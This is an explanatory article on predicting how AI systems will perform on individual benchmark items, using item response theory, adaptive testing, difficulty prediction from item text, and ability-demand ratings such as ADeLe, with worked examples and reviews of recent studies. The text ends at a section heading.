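Researchers estimate an item's difficulty b from answers to it, and a new item has none. Without b, they cannot compute σ(θ − b), even if they have measured the system's ability θ precisely. They can still average the chance of success over the difficulties of older items. Suppose half the items in a benchmark have b = 0 and half have b = 2. A system with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on each easier item and a 27% chance on each harder one, so the forecast for a new item from the same source is 50%.

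The forecast would be 50% for every new item, so it could not identify which items the system will fail. The system's actual success rate on a new task may also differ from 50%. To forecast results on individual new items, researchers must either first collect other systems' answers to those items or estimate difficulty from the items themselves.

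## Forecasting a new model from a few answers

Researchers can estimate the difficulty b and discrimination a of each item in a benchmark from earlier systems' answers. A new system's ability θ is then the only unknown, and a few answers are enough to estimate it roughly. Putting that estimate into the IRT formula gives a forecast for every other item in the benchmark.

*tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) claimed that 100 selected items are enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000. Adaptive testing, a method from educational exams, is meant to shorten the test further by using each answer to choose the next item.

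### Two rounds of an adaptive test

The test starts from a prior, a guess about the new system's ability before it has answered anything. A common choice is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which means assuming the system is probably about as able as the earlier ones.

The next step is to find the item whose answer would narrow this guess the most. In the two-parameter model, the usual measure is the Fisher information,

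I = a²p(1 − p),

where p is the system's chance of success at the current estimate of its ability. The product p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.99 it is only about 0.01, since an answer that everyone expects hardly changes the estimate. The formula comes from how far one answer pulls the estimate. That pull is a(r − p), where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the Fisher information is its variance.

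Suppose the benchmark has five items. The table gives each item's information at the two stages of the test and the resulting forecasts.

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.52 | Forecast after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | already answered | passed |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 | failed |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 58% |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 93% |
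| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 16% |

Item 1 has the most information at θ = 0, so the system attempts it first, and passes. The pass favours high abilities and the prior favours abilities near 0. The best compromise is the θ that maximises −θ²/2 + ln σ(2θ), which satisfies

θ = 2(1 − σ(2θ)).

The solution is θ ≈ 0.52. At this ability item 2 is the most informative, and the system fails it. The failure adds a second term:

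θ = 2(1 − σ(2θ)) − 2σ(2(θ − 1)).

The estimate falls to about 0.31 but not back to 0, because the system had only a 28% chance of passing item 2 and its failure was not very surprising.

Information from separate items adds up, and the prior counts as one unit. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total information, so the error drops from 1 to 0.75 after the first answer and to 0.63 after the second. The estimate is still very uncertain. The system's chance of answering item 4 correctly is 80% if its true ability is one standard error below the estimate and 98% if it is one standard error above.

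Real tests continue until they reach a set number of items or a set precision. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of loop for medical questions, with the same prior but a random first item. The best items for one system can be useless for another. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that the most informative items in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, changed drastically during a model's training.

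To estimate the benchmark score, researchers have to average the forecasts over the whole benchmark. The pass rate on the chosen items is not an estimate of that score, as *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out. Weak systems are given easier items than strong ones, so both may pass about half.

### Sixteen items, 112 other tasks

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this approach on tasks outside the short test, in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. They built a response matrix called WILD, which covers 65 models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. Every model answered every item under the same software, so the matrix has no gaps, unlike most public collections.

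Their statistical model gives each system one general ability that counts on every item, plus two narrower abilities that count more on some items than on others:

P(success) = σ(a(g + k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ − b)).

Here g is the general ability, θ₁ and θ₂ are the narrower ones, and k₁ and k₂ are the item's weights. For example, a system with g = 0.5, θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = −0.4 might be given two items, each with a = 1 and b = 1. If, besides g, the first item draws only on θ₁ and the second only on θ₂, the system has a 57% chance of passing the first and a 29% chance of passing the second. Using g alone, the forecast for both would be 38%.

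Sixteen answers are very few for estimating three abilities, so the fitting procedure favors parameters that let the general ability alone predict the results fairly well. The prior for a new system also uses the averages and correlations of earlier systems' abilities, so an answer that gives information about one ability shifts the estimates of the others too.

Choosing items is more complicated when estimating several abilities, because an item can be informative about an ability that the target tasks hardly use. Krumdick and colleagues choose the item that should most reduce uncertainty in the forecasts on the target tasks, rather than uncertainty in the abilities.

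They repeated the experiment with 20 random divisions of the models, each time treating 55 as earlier models and ten as new. For the main result, each new model answered items from 16 tasks, and the assessor forecast its score on 112 other tasks. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128.

Some of this error is noise in the scores, because each task's score came from only 128 withheld items. A forecaster who knew that a system's true success rate on a task was 70%, but nothing about the particular items, would still miss the observed score by about 3 points on average.

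Most of the gain comes from the first few answers, and the narrower abilities add little when there are so few. The next table shows the errors, in percentage points, for the simpler case in which the test items and the withheld items belong to the same task.

| Items answered | Pass rate, adjusted toward earlier models' average | One ability | Three abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.2 | 8.9 | 8.5 |
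| 16 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 128 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

On other tasks too, forecasts using one ability were about as accurate as those using three after 16 items. After 128 items, using three abilities gave a lower error on every task. The hardest system to forecast was Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, and using three abilities greatly reduced the forecast error for it. This would be expected if the narrower abilities matter mainly for systems that are much stronger in some areas than in others.

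### Counting tokens instead of items

The cost of running sixteen items depends on which items are chosen. With GPT-4o, an item about faulty data tables from one benchmark costs 60 times as much to run as an MMLU question about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divide each item's information by the average number of tokens that earlier models used on it, and choose the item with the highest ratio. For example, an item with information 1.0 that takes 6,000 tokens provides 0.17 units per thousand tokens. An item with information 0.2 that takes 100 tokens provides 2.0, so it is the better choice even though the system will need to answer more such items.

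This reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points by about 85%, from 141,000 to 22,000. The selection included fewer intermediate algebra questions, which are informative but need long answers, and more short questions, such as those in MMLU's miscellaneous category, which use about 120 tokens each. Choosing the items that used the fewest tokens, regardless of how informative they were, did much worse.

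### Tasks that were new only to the new model

The 112 tasks were unseen only in the sense that the new model had not attempted them. The 55 earlier models had answered every item in those tasks, including the ones used for scoring, and the assessor had estimated each item's difficulty. The item selection also used those estimates. This is therefore new-model prediction, and the method can't forecast results on a benchmark that nobody has run.

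The result is still useful to a developer who wants to estimate how a new model will do on a hundred existing tasks without running them all. But it does not predict how a system will do on a kind of work that no system has tried, which is a harder problem.

The main figures also give errors on task averages, so they don't measure how well the assessor separates the items a model passes from the ones it fails.

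The main analysis left out reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because they cost more and have extra settings. A small pilot with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used eight tasks for the test and eight for the forecasts, and found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned. One model on 16 tasks is limited evidence about reasoning models, which are now the systems people use most. Most of the items are short questions with definite answers, and Krumdick and colleagues caution that work with many steps or complex tool use may need abilities these items don't measure.

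Collecting the earlier models' answers also costs money. *ZipBench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a dozen methods for shortening benchmarks and finds that several need results from thousands of models. Its own method runs only six models, creates artificial systems by taking majority votes among subsets of the six, and uses the combined results to pick representative items. The shortened benchmarks are much longer than 16 items, though. The two versions of MMLU have 767 and 446 items, with average score errors of 1.0 and 1.7 points.

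Another way to reduce testing is to use whatever results already exist. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a method that works even if the earlier models did not all answer the same items.

### Telling similar models apart

A forecast that is off by 6 points can separate a strong model from a weak one, but people often want to compare models that are close. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures the minimum detectable difference, which is the smallest gap between two models on the full benchmark at which a very short test ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time.

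With ten items, the best method, Anchor Points, needed a gap of at least 3 points on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard and 6.5 on the science benchmark GPQA. It groups items that earlier models tended to find similar and takes one from each group. On MMLU, the tinyBenchmarks method needed 12.5 points, and a random choice of ten items needed 20. Random items do so badly because, over ten items, a model that is 3 points better passes only 0.3 more items on average.

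Using more items helps and makes the choice of items less important. With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the selection methods on the three larger benchmarks, and every method could rank models 2 points apart. With 1,000 items, Anchor Points was the worst method, possibly because almost half of its groups contained a single item while a few were very large.

Models of the same size tend to have similar scores, which makes them harder to rank from a few answers. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with about 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably rank pairs less than 5 points apart, and 51% of the pairs were that close. Even with 1,000 items, most methods needed a gap of at least 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that.

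These tests used fixed sets of items, so the figures don't directly apply to adaptive tests, which can focus on items near each model's level. But before relying on a handful of answers to tell whether a new version is 2 points better than the last, a developer needs evidence that the test can detect so small a difference.

### Models stronger than the earlier ones

A short test built from earlier models may have no items hard enough for a much better one. Suppose the hardest items have difficulty b = 2 and discrimination a = 2, and a new system has an ability of 4. It passes each of these items 98% of the time, so each provides only 0.07 units of information. Ten such items give a standard error of about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for a system whose ability is 2. If the new system passes all ten, a prior centred on 0 biases the estimate down to 2.9.

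Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found a similar bias in a method that does not use IRT. Their method selects items that are informative about the overall score but don't duplicate each other, then predicts the score with a regression. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the items, it beat the established methods on benchmarks whose items are marked right or wrong, but its forecasts tended to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using such a test on models much better or worse than the ones it was built from, because those models may pass or fail every item.

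The broadest evidence comes from *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. When the new models resembled the earlier ones, a random sample of items combined with a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. When the new models were stronger, accuracy dropped markedly and few methods beat the plain average of a random sample. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that benchmark prediction fails "just when it is most needed". A method they designed did beat that average consistently, but only by a modest amount.

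The WILD results do not show whether adaptive tests avoid this problem. Krumdick and colleagues chose the ten new models at random, so the 55 earlier ones usually included some that were as strong. A developer testing the most capable model yet has no equally strong earlier model to compare it with. The study's assessor also forecasts that any new model, however able, will fail an item that all the earlier models failed. This works well on average, but it will miss the first successes on the hardest items.

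### Items with no record

IRT cannot forecast performance on an item that no earlier system has answered. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) tries to overcome this limit by combining a short test with the text of the item. The new model first answers 100 reference items, and its passes and failures, recorded as ones and zeros, serve as its profile. A "generic" assessor, trained on the results of many earlier models, takes this profile along with either an embedding of a new item or measures of the item's similarity to each reference item. It then estimates the probability that the model will pass the new item, without needing the correct answer.

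They tested it on two collections. The first had 4,285 items from HELM-Lite, a smaller version of Stanford's HELM, with results from 30 models. The second had 37,529 reasoning items from 22 datasets, with results from 14 OpenAI models. To make the test harder, they held back every version of GPT-4 in the second collection and trained the assessor only on older models.

On new items from familiar datasets, the generic assessor had an AUROC only slightly below that of an assessor built for the new model alone. In the reasoning collection, the generic assessor needed the new model's results on only 100 reference items, while the specific one needed them on more than 26,000. Randomly chosen reference items worked about as well as ones chosen by clustering or factor analysis.

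An assessor trained on older models could underestimate GPT-4 on every item and still have a high AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the assessor ranks the items. This may be why the result looks better than the evidence on stronger models would suggest. Weaker models' results may help predict which items will be harder for a stronger model, but not how many it will pass.

Results were much weaker when the new items came from kinds of dataset absent from the assessor's training data, such as causal reasoning or legal questions. AUROC fell for every kind of assessor, in some cases below 0.4, which is worse than guessing. No method was consistently best, and the generic assessor sometimes did worse than one that did not use the new model's answers, or one that did not use any earlier models' results. It kept some predictive power on a few of the unseen kinds of dataset, including arithmetic.

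Pacchiardi and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict, though they acknowledge that better descriptions of the items might help. Poor descriptions would explain their results at least as well. An embedding can reveal which dataset an item probably comes from, and knowing how hard each familiar dataset is can be enough for a good pooled AUROC, but it doesn't help with a new dataset. The specific assessors also did poorly on some of the withheld groups, despite having thousands of the new model's own results, so a longer test of the model would probably not have solved the problem without better information about the items.

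## Predicting an item's difficulty from its content

Exam boards also need to estimate the difficulty of questions that nobody has answered. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), they usually put new questions into real exams without scoring them and estimate their difficulty from the candidates' answers. This is slow and expensive, so researchers have long tried to predict difficulty from the question itself. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 1981 study of reading tests in which surface features of the passages, questions and answers explained about three quarters of the variation in how many people answered each question correctly.

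In *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) cite a recent correlation of 0.77 between predicted and measured difficulty for school reading questions. But they call predicting the difficulty of unseen items "emerging" because it has so far worked only in restricted domains.

To predict difficulty for AI rather than for people, researchers apply the same method to a response matrix of AI systems. In *When AI Difficulty Is Easy*, Martínez-Plumed, Castellano and colleagues (2022) showed how to do this with standard regression models in several areas of AI, including automated reasoning. They wanted to know whether a system had failed because the item was hard or for some other reason. If a system fails an item with low predicted difficulty, the cause is probably something other than general difficulty.

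### One item, from text to forecast

Researchers estimate the difficulty b of old items from systems' answers, describe each item by its features, fit a formula that predicts b from those features, and apply the formula to the new item. Here are five invented old items with two features each.

| Old item | Reasoning steps | Specialist knowledge (1 = needed) | Difficulty b from past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
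| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The formula with the smallest squared errors on these items is

predicted b = −2.5 + steps + specialist knowledge.

Suppose the question about the Detroit drug-store owner requires three steps and specialist knowledge. Its predicted difficulty is then −2.5 + 3 + 1 = 1.5. For a system with ability θ = 2, the usual IRT formula gives a success probability of σ(2 − 1.5) = 62%, although no system has attempted the question.

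The forecast is only as accurate as the predicted difficulty. The system's chance of answering correctly is 38% if the question's true difficulty is 2.5, and 82% if it is 0.5.

Errors in predicted difficulty also make forecasts too extreme, even when the errors average to zero. Suppose a group of items has a predicted difficulty of 0, but half have a true difficulty of b = 1.5 and half have b = −1.5. The formula gives the system with θ = 2 an 88% chance of success on each item. Its true chances are 62% and 97%, which average to 80%. AUROC does not detect this fault, so researchers who predict difficulty this way should also check calibration.

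### Embeddings in place of chosen features

Someone has to choose features such as the number of steps, and features that work in one domain may not work in another. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, use an embedding e of the question instead, with the one-parameter model:

P(success) = σ(θ − f(e)).

They search directly for the function f that makes the recorded answers most probable, rather than estimating each difficulty first and then fitting a formula to the estimates. They call this "amortized calibration" because they collect answers only once, and f can then predict a new question's difficulty from its embedding alone. Their data covers 172 language models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets.

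Truong and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.83 for the one-parameter model. They hid a random 20% of the recorded answers and estimated each question's difficulty from the rest. Every question therefore still had recorded answers, so the figure does not measure how well f works on new questions. Difficulty is still worth predicting, because a significant part of the predictive power in this test came from the questions' difficulties rather than the systems' abilities.

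Truong and colleagues also report that predicted difficulties work about as well as difficulties estimated from answers, at a much lower cost. They mainly use them to measure systems' abilities, which tolerates errors in individual difficulties better than forecasting single items does. If the predicted difficulties of 100 questions are each off by about 1, and the errors are unrelated, the average difficulty is off by only about 0.1, but a forecast for any one of those questions still relies on a difficulty that is off by about 1.

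They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty for adaptive tests, rewarding it more the closer f's predicted difficulty was to the request. Because the reward depends on f's predictions, training may favour the kinds of questions that f misjudges. Checking whether the new questions are as hard as intended requires having systems answer them.

### Several dimensions

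With one ability and one difficulty, the forecasts rank the questions in the same order for every system. The contextual multidimensional model from Shang and colleagues allows the order to differ:

P(success) = σ(α + u·φ(e)).

Here α is the system's baseline in a scenario and u is a list of its strengths. The list φ(e) has the same length and is calculated from the question's embedding. The product u·φ(e) is large when the question suits the system. Suppose two systems have α = 0 and strengths (1, 0) and (0, 1). On a question with φ(e) = (2, −1), the first system has an 88% chance of success and the second has a 27% chance. On a question with φ(e) = (−1, 2), the chances are reversed.

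Shang and colleagues fit the model in two stages. They first find the values of α, u and φ that best reproduce the response matrix, without using the questions' text. They then train a small neural network to predict each question's φ from its embedding, and use the network's output as φ for new questions.

On new questions from a familiar scenario, the method ranked LLMs better than both the scenario averages and the one-parameter model of Truong and colleagues. It did not consistently beat a much simpler method that fits a separate logistic regression to the embeddings for each LLM. Embeddings therefore help within a scenario, but there is weaker evidence that systems share a few underlying strengths.

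In unfamiliar scenarios, even the 90th percentile of the AUCs for ranking a given LLM's questions was much closer to 0.5, and this percentile doesn't show how low the other AUCs were. For example, if the AUC were 0.55 for half of the LLMs and 0.30 for the other half, the 90th percentile would be 0.55, but the mean would be 0.425.

Random rankings also score above 0.5 at the 90th percentile, by an amount that depends on how many results go into each AUC. If 30 LLMs attempt each of many questions and half of them succeed on each, the 90th percentile of the AUC for random rankings of the LLMs is about 0.64. For random rankings of 1,000 questions, half of which one LLM solves, it is only about 0.52, because luck has much less effect with more results. The paper concludes that rankings of LLMs transfer between scenarios better than rankings of questions. That is plausible, but part of the gap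 may come from this difference in luck. Reporting medians and comparing them with random rankings would settle whether it does.

The test was also hard because Shang and colleagues trained the network on one scenario at a time. A network trained only on mathematics questions has no examples of what makes a trivia question hard. Training on a wider range of material might transfer better.

### Difficulty for coding agents

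Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, train on several benchmarks at once and use much more information about each item. They study agents that write software, where each item is a programming problem and hidden tests decide whether the agent has solved it. Running an agent once on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, so a forecast could save a lot of money.

They describe each item in two ways, as an embedding of the problem statement and reference solution, and as 15 ratings, twelve by Claude Opus 4.6 and three by GPT-5.4. Claude rates, for example, how much of the solution the problem statement gives away (0 to 3) and how complex it would be to find the cause of the bug (1 to 5). GPT-5.4 explores the program's files and rates properties such as how many places the repair will probably affect. A ridge regression then predicts the item's difficulty from the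 embedding or the ratings. It penalises large weights to avoid fitting the old items too closely.

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, and the paper gives each its own ability:

P(success) = σ(model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty).

With a model ability of 1.2 and a scaffold ability of 0.3, an agent has a 62% chance of solving an item of difficulty 1. Separating the two abilities lets researchers combine leaderboards, which rarely share agents but often share models or scaffolds. It also lets them forecast results for new pairings of model and scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasts for agents whose model and scaffold had only appeared separately had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.852 for a forecast from each item's past success rate. The method can't forecast results for a new model or a new scaffold, though, and Ge and colleagues warn that adding the two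 abilities may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

In the most demanding test, Ge and colleagues trained on three coding benchmarks and forecast results on a withheld fourth, either SWE-bench Pro or GSO, a set of problems about making programs run faster.

| Basis of the forecast | AUROC on SWE-bench Pro | AUROC on GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's average success rate | 0.571 | 0.637 |
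| Embedding | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Embedding and ratings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| IRT fitted to all results, including the withheld ones | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The ratings raised AUROC by more than 0.1 on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that some of what makes one coding problem hard carries over to another set of problems. The gain on GSO is less certain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.17. The fit in the last row used the same results it was forecasting, so it is not a realistic target, but the gap is still large. Ge and colleagues call these difficulties a coarse first estimate.

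Adding the embedding to the ratings made the forecasts worse on both unseen benchmarks, although it had slightly improved them in three out of four cases on new items from familiar benchmarks. An embedding can reflect details that predict difficulty only within one benchmark, such as which program an item comes from, while a rating of how hard a bug is to trace means much the same on any benchmark. Ratings also provide a reason for a forecast, which an embedding does not. Some researchers have gone further with rubrics that rate how much of each ability an item demands.

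The two withheld benchmarks were only partly new to the method. All four benchmarks involve programming, and SWE-bench Pro has a similar format to SWE-bench Verified, which was in the training data. Ge and colleagues also chose the 15 ratings by hand because they were useful across benchmarks, so results from the withheld benchmarks may have influenced the choice. The figures pool all agents, so they don't show how well the method ranks items for any one agent.

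### What is known before anyone solves the item

Some of these features require information that a user would not have. The problem statement is always available, and an agent can explore the program's files before it starts work. The tests usually belong to whoever built the benchmark, and a reference solution exists only if someone has already solved the problem. Ge and colleagues used new items from the same benchmark to measure what each source adds to the ratings.

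| Information used | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| + program's files | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| + tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| + reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

On GSO, forecasts from the information available to a user (the statement and the files) were no better than forecasts from each agent's average. Most of the gain came from the reference solution. This makes sense for a benchmark about speed, since "make this function faster" may require a one-line change or a complete redesign, and the request alone may not show which.

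On the other three benchmarks, the statement and files gave a useful forecast. Adding the tests and solution barely improved it on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. However, each item's information there included the benchmark's own label of easy, medium or hard, which may have partly made up for the missing tests and solution.

The figures for unseen benchmarks come from features based on the tests and solutions, so they apply to someone who has built a benchmark and wants to know how hard it is before paying to run models on it. Forecasts will probably be worse for a user with an unsolved problem from a new source.

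Faulty tests may also explain part of the large gain from showing the model the tests on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's audit found items whose tests require details that the request does not mention, such as the function name `get_annotation`. A model that sees the tests when it rates such an item could notice the mismatch and correctly predict failure, but that prediction would not help a user who wants to know whether the agent can make the repair. Ge and colleagues say that their experiments can't establish what causes difficulty, and suggest changing one part of an item at a time to find out.

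### Asking a language model how hard an item is

Asking a language model how difficult an item is would be simpler than using a regression. Two studies from 2026 tested this, but both asked models how difficult items are for people.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues used 1,443 questions from a reading and writing test for college admission, which the test's makers had labelled easy, medium or hard. They scored the models' labels by weighted kappa:

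κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Confusing easy with hard counts as a full disagreement, and a label that is one level off counts as a quarter of one. Kappa is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for labels unrelated to the true difficulty, even if many happen to be right. In one condition, GPT-3.5-turbo labeled every question medium, which was correct for 35% of them but gave a kappa of 0.

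Among the models that were only prompted, GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 scored highest, at 0.578, and labelled 62% of the 217 test questions correctly. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained on labelled questions, scored 0.625.

The 0.578 probably overstates what to expect, because it is the best of about 25 combinations of model and settings on the same 217 questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.447 at its default temperature, and 0.339 in a separate comparison with 1,338 questions, also at default settings.

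Newer models did worse. GPT-5.4 scored 0.197 and labelled 92% of the medium questions and 57% of the hard ones as easy. GPT-5, at its default settings, labelled no questions as hard. Wang, Jiao and colleagues suggest this is a "curse of knowledge", in which a model that answers the questions easily underestimates how hard they are for students.

The rank correlations in the same study suggest a more limited fault, that GPT-5 set its labels too low but ordered the questions about as well as GPT-4.1. At default settings, GPT-5 had a much lower kappa than GPT-4.1 (0.198 compared with 0.447), but its labels had a similar rank correlation with the true levels (0.457 compared with 0.503). Labelled examples should be able to correct most of such an error, and the researchers note that giving GPT-5 nine examples per question did help. Telling it to answer as a weak student also raised its kappa from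 0.136 to 0.433 on the larger set, but the same instruction helped other models little or made them worse.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) ranks questions by difficulty, so it doesn't need to estimate their absolute difficulty. It uses 667 questions from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. In a 2024 competition on the first set, the best system's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.25 with difficulty for real candidates. Medical exam writers follow rules against padding, misleading details and clues in the wording, so the text has few surface features that reveal a question's difficulty.

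Xiong and colleagues had six open-weight models compare pairs of questions and choose the harder one. Each question took part in at least 40 comparisons, and the models judged every pair twice, in both orders, in case they favoured whichever question came first. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the choices into a score d for each question, using the formula

P(question i is judged harder than question j) = σ(dᵢ − dⱼ).

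This is the one-parameter IRT formula with a second question in place of the system. Comparisons ordered the questions better than ratings from 0 to 100 did for all six models on the medical licensing exam and for five of the six on the physician assistants' exam. With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, the rank correlation rose from 0.35 with ratings to 0.42 with comparisons on the medical licensing exam, and from 0.41 to 0.44 on the physician assistants' exam. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most of the benefit. More comparisons did not help a model that judged difficulty poorly. Gemma 3 27B's correlation stayed at about 0.06 on the physician assistants' exam whether it made five comparisons per question or forty.

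The best combination of comparisons, simple item features and the models' own answers reached 0.447 and 0.494 on the two exams. Claude Opus 5 did about as well with a single rating per question, reaching 0.443 and 0.488. It was told that the questions were spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 100, so rating nearly all of them easy would have contradicted the prompt. This may explain why Claude Opus 5, a strong recent model, did well here while GPT-5.4 did badly on the reading test.

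The models that judged difficulty, whether by rating questions or comparing them, also received the correct answers. An exam board can provide these, but someone who doesn't yet know the answer to their question can't. The medical licensing questions were also public, so some models may have been trained on them, although results were similar on the other exam, whose difficulty data was not public.

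### Two kinds of difficulty

Even a good estimate of an item's difficulty for people may not help predict whether an AI system will fail it. Xiong and colleagues had 13 models answer the medical questions themselves and compared the results with difficulty for human candidates. Whether a model answered correctly had a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.27 with human difficulty, depending on the model and the exam. The probability a model gave to the correct option is a less crude measure than one right or wrong answer, but its correlation with human difficulty was still weak, at up to 0.39.

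Two weak links in a chain make a much weaker one. Suppose a judge's ratings correlate at 0.49 with difficulty for people, which in turn correlates at 0.27 with a model's failures. If nothing else connects the ratings to the failures, their correlation is about 0.49 × 0.27 = 0.13. A judge might do better if someone asked it about difficulty for AI, but neither study tested that. (Asking a model whether it will itself succeed is a different question again, because its forecast can draw on what it knows of its own abilities.)

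Ge and colleagues avoid the chain by using a language model only to describe the item. Claude rates how hard a bug is to trace, and a regression on the results of real agents determines how much weight that rating gets. The ratings do not have to match what people find hard, and if every rating is one point too low, the regression corrects for it.

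## Rating items by the abilities they demand

Ge and colleagues rated properties of programming problems, such as how hard a bug is to trace, that don't apply to legal or medical questions. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a method from Zhou and colleagues, rates every text question on the same general scales. An assessor could then learn from results on mathematics and law questions and apply this to chemistry questions. The ADeLe paper appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

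### Eighteen scales and a guessing score

A demand level is a rating of how much of one ability an item requires. ADeLe has a rubric for each of 18 scales, with a description of the ability, a definition of each level from 0 to 5+, and three example questions per level.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | Attention and scan; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; calibrating knowns and unknowns; mind modelling and social cognition; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatio-physical reasoning |
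| Knowledge | Applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality; volume |

The last two scales, volume and atypicality, cover difficulty that has little to do with ability. An exercise with ten simple additions, all of which must be right, is harder than one addition but requires no more quantitative reasoning. Its volume is higher, because volume rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. Atypicality measures how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, tests or online, where a model might have memorised it.

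A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong. For a question with four options it is 75.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to the share of people who can answer an item. A random group of 10^l people should have more than a 95% chance of including someone who answers a level l item correctly. That means about 3% of people can answer an item at level 2, and about 0.03% can at level 4.

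The examples do not always fit this definition. In the Sally-Anne test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The preprint suggests that this test may be level 4 for mind modelling, yet most adults pass it easily. In practice, the level a rater chooses depends on the rubric and its examples.

### One question and one model

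One of the published examples is a medical question about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o, which did the rating, gave it these levels:

| Level | Scales |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied sciences |
| 4 | Natural sciences |
| 3 | Verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal sciences, volume |
| 1 | Verbal expression, calibrating knowns and unknowns |
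| 0 | The other five scales |

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items in this way, producing 289,944 ratings. Fifteen models then answered all the items. The weakest, Babbage-002, solved 10% and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, solved 84%. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B solved 68%.

To measure Llama's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues group the items by their level on that scale and calculate Llama's success rate at each level. Almost every item also demands other abilities, so they keep only the items that don't demand any other ability at a higher level. The medical question has level 5 for applied sciences and level 4 for natural sciences, so it counts toward the applied-science curve but not the natural-science one.

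This leaves 3,785 items for natural science, of which 57 are at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. A falling logistic curve fitted to Llama's success rates crosses 50% at 4.3, so its ability on this scale is 4.3. Llama should pass about half of the items at that level, and more of the easier ones. (Strictly, the ability is the area under the curve. The two numbers are almost equal when the curve starts near 100%, and the area can't be negative.)

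Llama solved 62% of these 3,785 items. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 item would lower its average to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its estimated ability. The estimate uses no other system's answers, unlike an IRT ability, which can shift when researchers add new systems to the matrix.

Eighteen such curves give Llama an ability profile. The forecasts come from a separate model, a random forest, which takes an item's 19 numbers and gives Llama's chance of success. A forest consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts items by a series of thresholds. Here is an invented forest of three trees, applied to the medical question:

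- The first tree sorts it with items that have at least level 5 for applied sciences and level 4 for natural sciences. Llama solved 44% of those in the training data.
- The second sorts it with items at level 3 or above for both atypicality and logical reasoning, of which Llama solved 58%.
- The third uses volume and verbal comprehension, and reaches a group of which Llama solved 51%.

The forecast is the average, 51%. Each of the 15 models has its own forest, which takes about four seconds to train once the items have been rated.

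### Whether people agree with the ratings

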